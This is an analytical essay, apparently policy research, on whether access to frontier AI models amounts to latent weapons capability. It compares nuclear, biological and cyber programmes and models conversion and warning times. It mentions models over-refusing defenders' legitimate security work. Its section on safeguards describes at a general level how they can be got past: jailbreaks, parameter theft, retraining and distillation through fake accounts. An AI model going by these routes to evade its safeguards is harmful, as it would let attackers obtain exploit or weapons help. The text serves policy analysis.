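The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. Attackers can also run open-weight models on their own computers. Haigh expects these models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, since they trail the frontier by four to six months. AISI had measured that gap at six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

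After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. Haigh wants organisations to do this within hours, but many take much longer, and some cannot do it at all. The NCSC's annual review found that energy and other critical sectors still depend on old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. A power company may need years to replace these systems, but a model can help an attacker on the day it becomes available.

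The balance therefore probably differs between targets. It may favor makers of widely used browsers and operating systems, which have skilled staff and can send fixes to most users quickly. Hospitals, local governments and small manufacturers are in a weaker position because they have few security staff and run software that they did not write. Haigh advises owners to replace or take offline any equipment that they cannot scan, fix or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

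## Whether access to a frontier model counts as latency or hedging

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same trained parameters but looser safeguards in biology and computer security, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organisations. On the same day OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

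Both companies can therefore do more with their models than they let most customers do. Whether this gives them, or anyone else with access, a latent weapon depends on what the safeguards block, who could remove those safeguards, and how much work it would then take to make a weapon.

### What the safeguards block

Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities but won't write exploits for them. The service passes requests for exploits and research questions in the life sciences to one of Anthropic's weaker Opus models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programmes for vetted users who need fewer restrictions, one for computer security and one for biology. Anthropic developed the biology programme with the US government, and so far only American organisations have Mythos 5.1.

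Anthropic also makes a version with no safeguards, described in its system card as "helpful-only". The small group with full access to Astra includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI declined to name the companies.

| Version | Who can use it | Limits on dangerous work |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | The public | Weaker models answer requests for exploits or research biology |
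| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations, so far all American | Looser in the user's own field |
| "Helpful-only" version of the same model | Anthropic and testers it chooses | None |
| Astra, general version | OpenAI's customers | No access to the most advanced cyber abilities |
| Astra, full version | A small group that includes the US government | Monitoring by OpenAI |

The blocked abilities are substantial. Anthropic found that an earlier Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The human developers in RAND's study took a median of 22 days, but they were working on undisclosed flaws, and the 31-minute figure is a single result rather than an average.

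Developers make these paired versions because people who defend networks need many of the same abilities as attackers. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards checking who uses them. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, when many defenders were complaining that ordinary models refused too often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). As more people join these programmes, preventing misuse will depend more on how well the companies vet them.

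Removing the safeguards from Fable 5.1 would make it more dangerous, but what else an attacker needed would depend on the weapon. Someone who wanted to break into any poorly defended company would have nearly everything they needed, while someone who wanted a biological weapon would have better advice but still need a dangerous organism, a laboratory and a way to spread the agent. Safeguards are therefore a much larger share of the total barrier to cyberattacks than to biological weapons.

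### Who could remove them

The developer could use the model without safeguards almost at once, since it already makes such a version. The only obstacles are its own policies, the law and the chance that its staff might refuse.

The US government has shown that it can cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in US use of export controls on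 AI.

An order to withdraw a model is different from an order to remove its safeguards, and the June case does not show that Washington could force a company to remove safeguards. With Astra, Washington may not need to, because it already has full access to the model's cyber abilities.

A thief could copy a model's parameters and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats protecting parameters as one of the three main ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, along with controlling advanced chips and building safeguards into models.

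Distillation, or training a new model on a better one's answers, is a slower kind of theft. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and can release the resulting model without adequate safeguards. New accounts using Fable 5.1 cannot edit parts of a conversation while keeping the model's earlier reasoning, which makes one common distillation technique harder. A distiller who can reach only the public version probably learns less about exploits than someone who steals the parameters, because Fable 5.1 does not write exploits.

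Ordinary users can try to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to answer despite its safeguards. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the company, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that nobody found one that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and it expects people to find general ones eventually. It therefore tried to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 narrow or expensive, and at launch it kept customers' data for 30 days to study any that appeared. Since releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic has let eligible customers use both models without keeping their data.

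A developer that monitors its user accounts can provide some warning of misuse, much as IAEA inspectors can for nuclear material. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its plutonium, but they may notice in time for others to respond. The developer cannot provide this warning if the attacker runs the model on their own computers.

Open-weight models make this possible without theft. Peter Haigh estimates that they trail the frontier by four to six months. OpenAI began to release Astra in September 2026, so his estimate would put an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities between January and March 2027. AISI's older measurement of six to ten months would put it between March and July.

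These dates are rough because models with similar overall scores can differ on particular tasks, and running a very large model takes expensive hardware. Even so, restricting Astra probably delays a patient attacker by months rather than years. Part of anyone's cyber latency is now the time until somebody else publishes a good enough model.

### Is a model a good marker of latency?

Enrichment and reprocessing plants are a useful marker of nuclear latency because they are scarce, necessary and specific. A frontier model is much less scarce, necessary and specific.

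| Property | Enrichment or reprocessing plant | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data | Few developers, but hundreds of millions of users |
| Necessary | Yes, for every nuclear bomb | No |
| Specific | Makes reactor fuel or bomb material | Used for almost any office, coding or research task |

How scarce frontier models are depends on whether we count their owners or their users. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that only a few countries produce frontier models, although many groups are not far behind. But Anthropic described Fable 5 as available to hundreds of millions of people. A country can use a model without building one, whereas it cannot make a bomb by renting time on a foreign enrichment plant.

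A frontier model is not necessary for making weapons. The Soviet Union, Iraq, Aum Shinrikyo and the designers of Stuxnet all made them without AI, so a list of countries with frontier models would have missed them all.

Most use of these models also has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, even though the company set them cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. That figure does not measure how many dangerous requests the safeguards missed, but it would be unlikely if weapons work were the technology's main use.

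Computing hardware might be a better marker because it is physical and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to track where the most advanced chips are. But chips are not specific to weapons work, since the same data centre can process a hospital's records one week and run a weapons project the next.

Pruet and colleagues propose a hardware measure that comes closer to latency. Their "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. The term applies "latency" directly to AI, and the measure improves on a simple count of chips. A country with an enormous number of chips scattered among private companies might be slower to use them in a crisis than a rival that has fewer but has already connected them to its armed forces.

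Unlike Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 ratings, this measure includes a time. But it only covers the time until the computers are ready, which may be long before anyone has a weapon. The same mobilisation time could be followed by a cyberattack within days or by a biological programme that takes years.

Access to a model counts as latency only in combination with whatever else the weapon requires. An indiscriminate cyberattack may require little more than a computer and an internet connection, so a person with an unrestricted model could be hours or days from launching one. The same person has little or no biological latency without materials, a laboratory and people who can work in it. A government that already has those may gain some biological latency from the model, but examining the model alone would not establish how much.

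### Is anyone hedging with AI?

Levite and Dalton's four features of a threshold state (an intention, a programme, a plan and a political use) can help identify a deliberate weapons option. Of these four, AI developers come closest to having a programme, and only for cyberattacks, where OpenAI rates Astra as "Critical".

Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security tools a critical source of revenue, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to network defenders and life scientists. These stated commercial aims are enough to explain why a company would build a model that can find and exploit flaws.

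Some of the developers' safety work could look like a weapons plan to a suspicious outsider. Anthropic makes a version of its model without safeguards, asks specialists to try to produce dangerous plans with it, and has other experts assess the results. Similar work on nuclear warheads would alarm an inspector. But Anthropic does this to decide which safeguards to apply, and it publishes its conclusions, so the work is weak evidence of hedging even though it may leave the company with dangerous knowledge.

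The political side is less clear. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democratic countries should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian ones do. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites Altman and Amodei as supporters of a race. But wanting one's own side to lead in a general technology is quite different from keeping open the option to build a particular weapon.

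Officials are sometimes much more explicit about wanting a nuclear option. Levite and Dalton report that many South Korean politicians and some former officials openly call for "nuclear latency", meaning the ability to develop nuclear weapons. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, has said his country should pursue a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". A government would be making a comparable statement about AI if it announced that it wanted a frontier model so that it could make a biological weapon if it had to. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a purpose like this.

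Governments are more plausible hedgers than companies because they have armed forces, secret budgets and laboratories. But the US government is not hedging on cyber weapons, since it already has a large military cyber force that carries out attacks. Astra could make that force more capable, much as the Soviet reserve plants would have enlarged an existing arsenal.

Evidence of hedging with biological weapons would have to show more than access to a model. It might show, for example, that a government was paying a company to keep an unrestricted model ready for weapons work, had assigned biologists to use it and had reserved a factory for the product. The public record of Fable, Mythos and Astra does not establish that any state or company is deliberately keeping such an option. It does not rule out a secret plan either, because a government would have no reason to let a company disclose one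 when releasing a model.

Developers fit Levite and Dalton's narrow sense of latency, an unintended by-product of peaceful work, better than they fit hedging. Anthropic and OpenAI know about the by-product because they test for it before releasing their models, but knowing that a product could help someone make a weapon is different from keeping it for that purpose.

The distinction between latency and hedging could become harder to maintain if a company began designing its models around possible military needs. A contract to provide a model for ordinary staff work would be weak evidence that somebody wanted a military option. Training a model on secret weapons data and withholding that model from all other customers would be much stronger evidence.

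### Weapons that nobody planned

The most important effect of AI may be to make new kinds of weapons possible, which we would miss by asking only how quickly someone could make a known one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would speed up every kind of military innovation. Their examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure and a way of finding nuclear submarines at sea. They also expect "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can yet describe.

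General research ability could be a form of latency even without a weapons programme. A country might train a model to develop better batteries and later discover that the same research had made its military drones much more effective. Outsiders who looked only for signs of a known weapon would have missed the capability.

To show how this could upset nuclear deterrence, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years later, the field would have advanced by about a century at the old rate. The last of the twelve new American Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have deployed, but the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. The example is not a forecast, but it shows how faster research in general could threaten a weapon system that nobody had set out to defeat.

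Access to a frontier model might also reduce warning time. A traditional weapons laboratory needs many scientists, large budgets and test sites, which outsiders can look for. Pruet and colleagues think that advances made inside a small data centre might be essentially invisible to an adversary. This is most plausible for software and theory. Engineers developing a new submarine detector would still have to build sensors and test them at sea.

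Current models offer some evidence that general ability can produce useful results in specialised fields. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 free protein-design software and asked it to design molecules that would attach to 12 biological targets. Two outside organisations tested the designs in laboratories, and nearly half worked, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic considers typical. This is better evidence than a written test score because the designs were tested as real molecules.

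But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and designing a molecule that attaches to its target is only the first step in developing many drugs. A weapon would also need later development and testing. The experiment supports the claim that AI can speed up part of research, but it doesn't show that AI could take an unexpected idea all the way to a fielded weapon.

Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of making 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science in 25 years. Pruet and colleagues contrast this goal with a warning from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could even slow science down if it gave accurate predictions from wrong theories, because scientists might then take longer to abandon those theories. Pruet and colleagues find the case for faster science increasingly strong but write that there are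 very few measurements of the effect and no sound way to project it.

Armed forces may also be slow to use what AI discovers. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, compared a military that cannot absorb the technology to a person at a feast who cannot open their mouth. He told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI would depend mainly on how well institutions absorbed it.

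Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would automatically let a country completely dominate the others. Their argument weakens the case for a decisive superweapon but does not rule out smaller military surprises, which could still matter a good deal.

### The objection that everything becomes a latent weapon

An advanced chemical industry has reactors, trained chemists and experience with dangerous materials. If general research ability is enough for latency, then every country with such an industry or a good university biology department has a latent arsenal. Defining latency this broadly does little to identify countries that might soon have a weapon.

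One reply is that these countries do have some latency. A chemical company might count as latent if we allow it two years to build a weapon, but not two weeks. The objection is strongest against people who use "latency" without specifying a time frame. They repeat the mistake of the older nuclear indices based on general industrial capacity.

Defenders of the AI comparison can also point out that a factory stays in one place and makes a limited range of products, while a model can help with many kinds of work and anyone who obtains its parameters can copy it in full. These differences are good reasons to watch models closely, but defenders still need to say which weapon a model would help with and what else its holder would need.

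The requirement to give a conversion time seems impossible to meet for unplanned weapons, because nobody has imagined them. Analysts could still estimate how much a model speeds up research in a militarily important field, such as undersea sensing. Access to the model seems more accurately described as a general increase in research speed than as a latent capability for every possible weapon.

A second objection comes from the nuclear record. Levite argues that analysts often wrongly concluded that states wanted nuclear weapons. The risk of this mistake seems greater with AI because almost every advanced model has some military use. An analyst who expects to find a weapons programme could interpret a biology test, a security contract or a new data centre as part of one.

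The broad definition of latency partly avoids this problem because it does not require intent. But other governments may still hear "latent weapon" as an accusation and respond to the capability as if the intent already existed.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government in June shows how such a response can affect customers. According to the company, the government acted after learning of a narrow jailbreak that had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the danger sound small, and it said the government's letter gave no details. But customers certainly lost access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the order took Fable 5 offline worldwide for about two weeks.

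Levite's work also suggests that waiting for proof could be risky. Nuclear weapons programmes usually mature slowly enough for other governments to learn why a state is pursuing the technology, and perhaps dissuade it. If AI shortens a programme from years to months, governments will have less time to correct an early mistake about intent, whether they were too suspicious or too trusting. This is a good reason to watch the physical parts of a programme, such as laboratories and test sites, because outsiders can learn more from them than from the model.

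### Could AI latency deter an enemy?

Fuhrmann describes three ways that latent nuclear capability can deter: by proliferation, by delayed attack and by doubt. These give some idea of whether AI could deter in the same way, but the comparison is speculative because no published study appears to have tested it for AI.

Spain tried deterrence by proliferation in 1973, when it showed the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study indicating that the country could build a nuclear weapon quickly. War on the Rocks interprets this as a demand for more American protection. A country could in principle make a similar threat with AI, for instance by warning that it would use an unrestricted model to develop new weapons if its allies abandoned it.

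The threat would be harder to believe than Spain's because having a model does not show how soon a weapon would follow. It might also have less effect. Governments dislike the spread of nuclear weapons partly because so few countries have them, but many countries already have military cyber forces, so a threat to create one more would alarm other governments much less. A threat to build biological weapons would cause more alarm, but it would also mean threatening to break the Biological Weapons Convention.

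AI has an advantage over nuclear latency for deterrence by delayed attack, because a country that could launch cyberattacks within days would not have to survive for months before retaliating. But quick attacks tend to hit whichever targets are vulnerable, and precise attacks on an enemy's power grid may still take months to prepare. Leaders planning an invasion might go ahead if they expected only scattered damage to hospitals and small companies.

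The leading AI powers, the United States and China, already have nuclear weapons and active cyber forces, so a promise to build another weapon later would add little to what they can threaten now. A smaller country without such forces might gain more if it could keep using a frontier model during a war. If a foreign company ran the model, that company or its government might cut off access.

Deterrence by doubt seems to fit frontier models best. Inspectors can measure Japan's plutonium, but counting the chips in a data centre would not show them what a country had discovered with its models. A rival might therefore worry that a country with very advanced AI had already found a new way to detect submarines or break codes, even if it had not.

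Doubt about whether a state has a weapon can provoke an attack as well as prevent one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that Iran's threshold capability failed to deter major conventional attacks by Israel and later the United States. Between 2023 and 2025, Iran's security generally got worse as its nuclear capability grew. This one case cannot prove that the capability caused the attacks, since Iran was also in conflict with Israel through groups it supported, but it does show that being close to a weapon does not reliably protect a state.

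Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one state dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks that disrupt a model's training to strikes on data centres. In their theory, the fear of sabotage deters the state building the AI, which is almost the reverse of Fuhrmann's idea that a latent capability deters the state's enemies.

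Pruet and colleagues explain that if AI improves gradually, a country that is behind loses little by waiting and could lose a great deal by attacking. If it expects a sudden jump that would give its rival a decisive advantage, attacking first may seem less dangerous. Its beliefs about the pace of progress therefore matter as much as the actual pace. The country is less likely to attack early if it is confident that it would have time to respond to a new capability.

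Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to benefit from nuclear latency. Everyone knows they can make fissile material, and few people think they are trying to build a bomb. An AI power would find it hard to be as convincing on both points. It could show what its models can do by publishing strong test results, but it would have no simple way to prove that it had not asked them to design a weapon.

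## Comparing the cases and estimating conversion time

The table lists what each state or group had at the start, what it still needed and how long the rest took. An observed time comes from the known dates of events. An officially estimated time comes from a government or a programme's own staff. An inferred time rests on indirect evidence, such as plans or tests.

| Case | Capacity at the start | Missing steps | Time | Bottleneck | Signs visible to outsiders |
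|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Plutonium, nuclear industry, space rockets | Metal core, warhead, delivery, trained units | Within a year for a crude device (officially estimated, 1999) | Probably the warhead | Plutonium leaving inspected sites |
| Iran, early 2025 | Near-weapons-grade uranium, missiles | Final enrichment, metal core, device, warhead | Three to six months for a device (officially estimated) | Work on the device | Enrichment or movement of uranium at inspected sites |
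| Iraq's nuclear crash programme, 1990 | Reactor fuel, early designs | Extraction, further enrichment, device, delivery | At least 28 months for a device (officially estimated, never finished) | Device and centrifuge plant | Fuel missing at inspections |
| Soviet reserve plants | Tested agents, factories, staff | Mass production, filling, delivery | Up to a year to start mass production (inferred) | Start-up, then delivery | Few without an informant |
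| Iraq's biological weapons, 1985–90 | Small research group | Agents, factory, munitions | About five years to filled weapons (observed) | Production and equipment | Imports, a guarded factory |
| Aum's sarin | A chemist, money, buildings | Production, means of release | About a year to a lethal attack (observed) | Production in quantity | Smells, traces in soil |
| Aum's biological weapons | Money and some training | A dangerous organism, skill | No working weapon in five years (observed) | The organism | Smells, residue near a building |
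| AI advice on biology or chemistry | A model, plus whatever the user has | Depends on the user | No reliable figure | Usually physical work | Orders, laboratories |
| AI cyberattack on any weak target | An unrestricted model | Very little | Hours to days (inferred) | Access to the model | Perhaps none before the intrusion |
| Cyberattack on a chosen target | Skilled team | Access, knowledge of the target, testing | From four months to two years or more (observed) | Access and knowledge of the target | Traces inside the network |

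The times cannot be ranked because they start and end at different points. Iran's figure ends with a device, while Aum's sarin figure ends with an attack that killed people. None of the nuclear times was observed.

The contrast between Iraq's two rushed programmes of 1990 suggests that conversion time depends more on what was missing at the start than on the type of weapon.

### Treating a weapons programme as a network of tasks

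Nuclear analysts already have ways to estimate conversion time. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown et al., 2006) describes an industrial project that runs from refining uranium ore to assembling a small batch of bombs. Some tasks can start only when others have finished, and the longest chain of such tasks, called the critical path, determines the finishing date. A state can finish sooner by choosing a faster technology or by putting more resources into tasks on the critical path, but help with other tasks doesn't change the date.

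*Nuclear Weapons Latency* describes a computer simulation that uses such a network to estimate how long a state would need to produce a deliverable weapon. The simulation assumes that the state has already decided to build one, and that analysts know which tasks remain and can estimate how long each will take. The paper checks the simulation against the American, Pakistani and South African programmes, because future programmes can't be tested by experiment.

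A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who brought centrifuge designs home from Europe, changed Pakistan's route to the bomb but, judging by the simulation, may have made little difference to the total time. This result is surprising, and historians might disagree with it. It is still a useful warning about AI, because expert knowledge can change how a programme proceeds without making it much faster.

### When AI speeds up one part of the work

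A simple formula gives a first estimate of how much time AI could save. T is the original conversion time, f is the share of the critical path that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The new time is:

**T × [(1 − f) + f/s]**

The first term covers the work that AI does not speed up, and the second covers the work it speeds up. As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the total can never fall below T × (1 − f).

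Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, from a 1967 argument about how much faster a program runs on many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI, where the part that still needs human thought sets the limit. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If AI does a fifth of a job 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster.

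Suppose one weapon takes 36 months, of which 12 are research that AI can speed up and 24 are building, production and testing that it can't. Suppose another takes 10 months, of which 9 are software work.

| Speed-up of the AI share | 36-month effort | 10-month effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 10 months |
| 2 times | 30 months | 5.5 months |
| 10 times | 25.2 months | 1.9 months |
| 100 times | 24.1 months | 1.1 months |
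| Unlimited | 24 months | 1 month |

The same tenfold improvement shortens the longer effort by 30 per cent and the shorter one by 81 per cent. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in speed. In the 36-month effort, doubling the speed of research saves six months, while going from ten times to a hundred times the original speed saves about one.

Aum's sarin is a rough real example. Making the first laboratory sample took only about one of the twelve months before the Matsumoto attack, so completing that stage instantly would still have left about eleven months.

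Finding realistic values of f and s is much harder than using the formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research mixed. It cites a test in which AI agents beat people at two-hour research tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. That test is now old, and newer models have completed cybersecurity tasks that would take an expert longer than eight hours. The report also objects that researchers can need a long time to find out whether a change improved a model, and this objection has held up better. Faster thinking does not remove that wait. A weapons programme has similar waits whenever it tests something physical.

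A better model does not necessarily raise both f and s. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI research, distinguishes models that can do more kinds of task from models that do the same work with less computing. A more capable model spreads a fixed amount of computing over more tasks, whereas a more efficient one increases the supply of automated labour. For weapons, this suggests that a group with a very capable model but few computers might have a large f and a low s.

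### What the formula omits

The formula assumes that tasks follow one another in a fixed order, that each succeeds the first time, and that AI changes only their speed, none of which is true of real programmes.

In the ten-month effort, a second team might spend six months getting into the target's network while the first writes the software. A tenfold speed-up would cut the software work from nine months to less than one, but getting access would still take six. The final month of other work would bring the total to seven months, compared with 1.9 months if the access work weren't needed.

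Failed attempts add to conversion time. If a production run takes three months and works one time in three, a group will need nine months on average. Advice that raises the chance to two in three halves that to four and a half months, even though each run still takes three months. Bad advice lowers the chance and lengthens the average. Aum's biological programme is the extreme case, because it used a harmless organism and repeating the work would never have produced a weapon.

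**Automated laboratories** could move work from the share that AI cannot speed up to the share that it can, although cells would still take time to grow even with robots working all night. If six of the 24 months of physical work in the longer example also went ten times faster, the total would fall from 25.2 months to 19.8.

**New designs.** A model might find a design that eliminates a step, which could save more time than speeding the step up. But a new design can also add steps, as Iraq's plan to use reactor fuel did, so it may not save all the time the old step would have taken.

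A programme could also use AI to do more instead of finishing earlier. *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues that in routine work, extra agents let people handle more problems in the same time. Similarly, a weapons team might explore five designs in the months it once spent on one. Its conversion time would stay the same, but its weapon might be better or more likely to work.

### How warning time shrinks

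Suppose foreign governments notice each hypothetical effort six months after it begins. Because that delay is the same in every case, each month that AI saves shortens their warning time by a month.

| Effort | Warning without AI | Warning with a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 30 months | 19.2 months |
| 10 months | 4 months | None: the weapon is ready about four months before anyone notices |

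For the longer effort, conversion time falls by 30 per cent but warning time falls by 36 per cent. For the shorter one, warning time falls to zero, although some conversion time remains.

However, detection may depend on an event rather than on elapsed time. If outsiders notice the 36-month effort only when construction begins, after the research is finished, they have 24 months' warning with or without AI. AI reduces warning mainly when it speeds up work after the visible step.

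The IAEA makes a similar comparison when it plans inspections. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that inspectors should detect missing material in roughly the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA calls this "conversion time", a much narrower use of the term than the one here. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the state has already made and tested the non-nuclear parts. AI would therefore shorten the time inspectors have if it sped up the metalworking, but not if it helped with the non-nuclear parts.

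The IAEA accepts slower detection in countries where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. That makes sense if secret preparation is hard. If AI made preparation easier to hide, the IAEA would have reason to reconsider how much extra time it allows.

### Why estimates involving AI expire quickly

An estimate for Japan can stay useful for years because the main input, the country's plutonium stockpile, hardly changes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025) gives a total of 44.5 tonnes for the end of 2023, and the total two years later was only 0.1 tonnes lower. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects no plutonium from the Rokkasho plant before April 2027. Japan's warhead expertise could change faster than its stockpile.

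Estimates of what AI can do have changed within months, as AISI found with its doubling time for cyber tasks and its prediction about Zero Energy.

This matters more when AI can do a larger share of the work. Suppose AI makes its share twice as fast today and this speed-up doubles every six months, reaching eight times after a year. The ten-month, software-heavy effort would take 5.5 months today and 2.1 months a year from now. The 36-month effort would fall only from 30 months to 25.5. Within a year, today's estimate would be badly wrong for the software-heavy effort but still roughly right for the other.

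These estimates can also become too short if a software maker fixes the flaws an attacker was relying on or a developer withdraws the model. An estimate of AI-assisted conversion time is therefore of little use without a date, the name of the model and a statement of who has access to it.

### A model of secret nuclear programmes

The formula covers only what happens after somebody has decided to build a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) examines how often states might decide to try and whether others would catch them. It focuses mainly on about ten technologically advanced countries that know how to make fissile material but have not built a bomb. It is one of the few published attempts to connect AI with nuclear latency in a formal model.

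They describe a race between two groups of technologies. One group helps states build weapons in secret, and includes AI, 3D printing and better simulation software. The other helps outsiders detect them, and includes satellites, environmental sampling and AI that searches trade records. Commercial demand drives continuous improvement in the first group. Governments tend to improve detection in jumps after a crisis, as they did after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

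Allison and Herzog worry particularly that AI could replace scarce specialists and make tacit knowledge easier to pass on. A state can do much of the warhead work in small laboratories, where it is already hard to detect. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more optimistic about preventing proliferation because states may struggle to absorb new technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because most countries will already have skilled users. They compare these users to the Ukrainian drone racers who formed the core of their country's military drone operations.

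The calculation has four parts.

In the race between concealment and detection, concealment starts at 20 points and detection at 50, on an abstract scale. Concealment follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the supply of material. Detection gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7.

**The chance of detection** depends on the gap between the two scores. By the published equation, monitors catch about 98 per cent of attempts when their score is ten points higher, about 12 per cent when it is ten points lower, and never less than 10 per cent.

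The **yearly hazard** is the rate at which states begin secret attempts. Allison and Herzog give each of the ten states a 0.5 per cent chance per year, which comes to 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years.

Multiplying the hazard by the chance of escaping detection and adding the results over ten years gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The formula P = 1 − e^(−R) treats attempts as independent random events and gives P, the probability of at least one undetected attempt. If R is 0.40, the chance of no undetected attempt is e^(−0.40), or 67 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 33 per cent.

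The scenarios differ in how fast concealment improves at first. In "Limited AI" it doubles every three years, in "Disruptive AI" every 25 months, and in "Transformative AI" every seven months. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", a large early investment that adds 32 points to detection in three steps by year 6. In their "opportunism" variation, more states try once concealment is far ahead, and the hazard can rise to four times its normal level.

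| Ten-year result | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | R = 0.17, P = 0.16 | R = 0.26, P = 0.23 | R = 0.40, P = 0.33 |
| With moonshot | R and P near 0 | R = 0.13, P = 0.12 | R = 0.39, P = 0.32 |
| With opportunism | R = 0.17, P = 0.16 | R = 0.36, P = 0.30 | R = 1.44, P = 0.76 |
| With both | R and P near 0 | R = 0.13, P = 0.12 | R = 0.90, P = 0.59 |

The most extreme scenario gives a 76 per cent chance that at least one secret programme escapes detection within ten years. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves moderately. If AI improves very fast, they favour controls on the technology and efforts to reduce states' desire for a bomb. They present the model as a way to structure the problem and do not offer the numbers as predictions.

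### Which assumptions drive the result

In the standard results, R is roughly 0.045 times the number of years that concealment is ahead, because detection fails abruptly when concealment takes the lead. The 0.045 is a hazard of 0.05 per year multiplied by a 90 per cent chance of escape. In Limited AI, concealment takes the lead after 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years give an R of 0.17. In Transformative AI, it leads for about 8.9 of the ten years, which gives 0.40.

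Faster AI progress would therefore raise R only slightly. If concealment doubled every four months instead of every seven, it would take the lead about five months sooner, and R would rise from 0.40 to about 0.42. The jump to 1.44 comes from the political assumption of opportunism.

Allison and Herzog say they had no precedent to measure, so they chose settings for opportunism that seemed plausible. If the hazard could at most double, rather than quadruple, the extreme scenario would give an R of about 0.75 and a probability of 53 per cent. If the hazard could rise sixfold, the probability would be about 88 per cent.

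The basic hazard matters as much, since R is directly proportional to it, but their main sensitivity test does not vary it. As a check, they count four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024, which gives a rate of 0.11 a year, or 0.06 without the two that began before 1991. The extreme scenario's probability would be about 96 per cent at a rate of 0.11 and about 51 per cent at half the standard rate. The count also leaves out any programmes that stayed hidden, which are the ones the model is about.

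The minimum chance of detection affects R less than one passage in the article suggests. Allison and Herzog write that raising it from 10 to 15 per cent halves R in the fastest scenarios. By their equation, the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent, lowering R by about 6 per cent. The results in their appendix are consistent with the equation, since raising the minimum from 5 to 25 per cent lowers R by only about a fifth.

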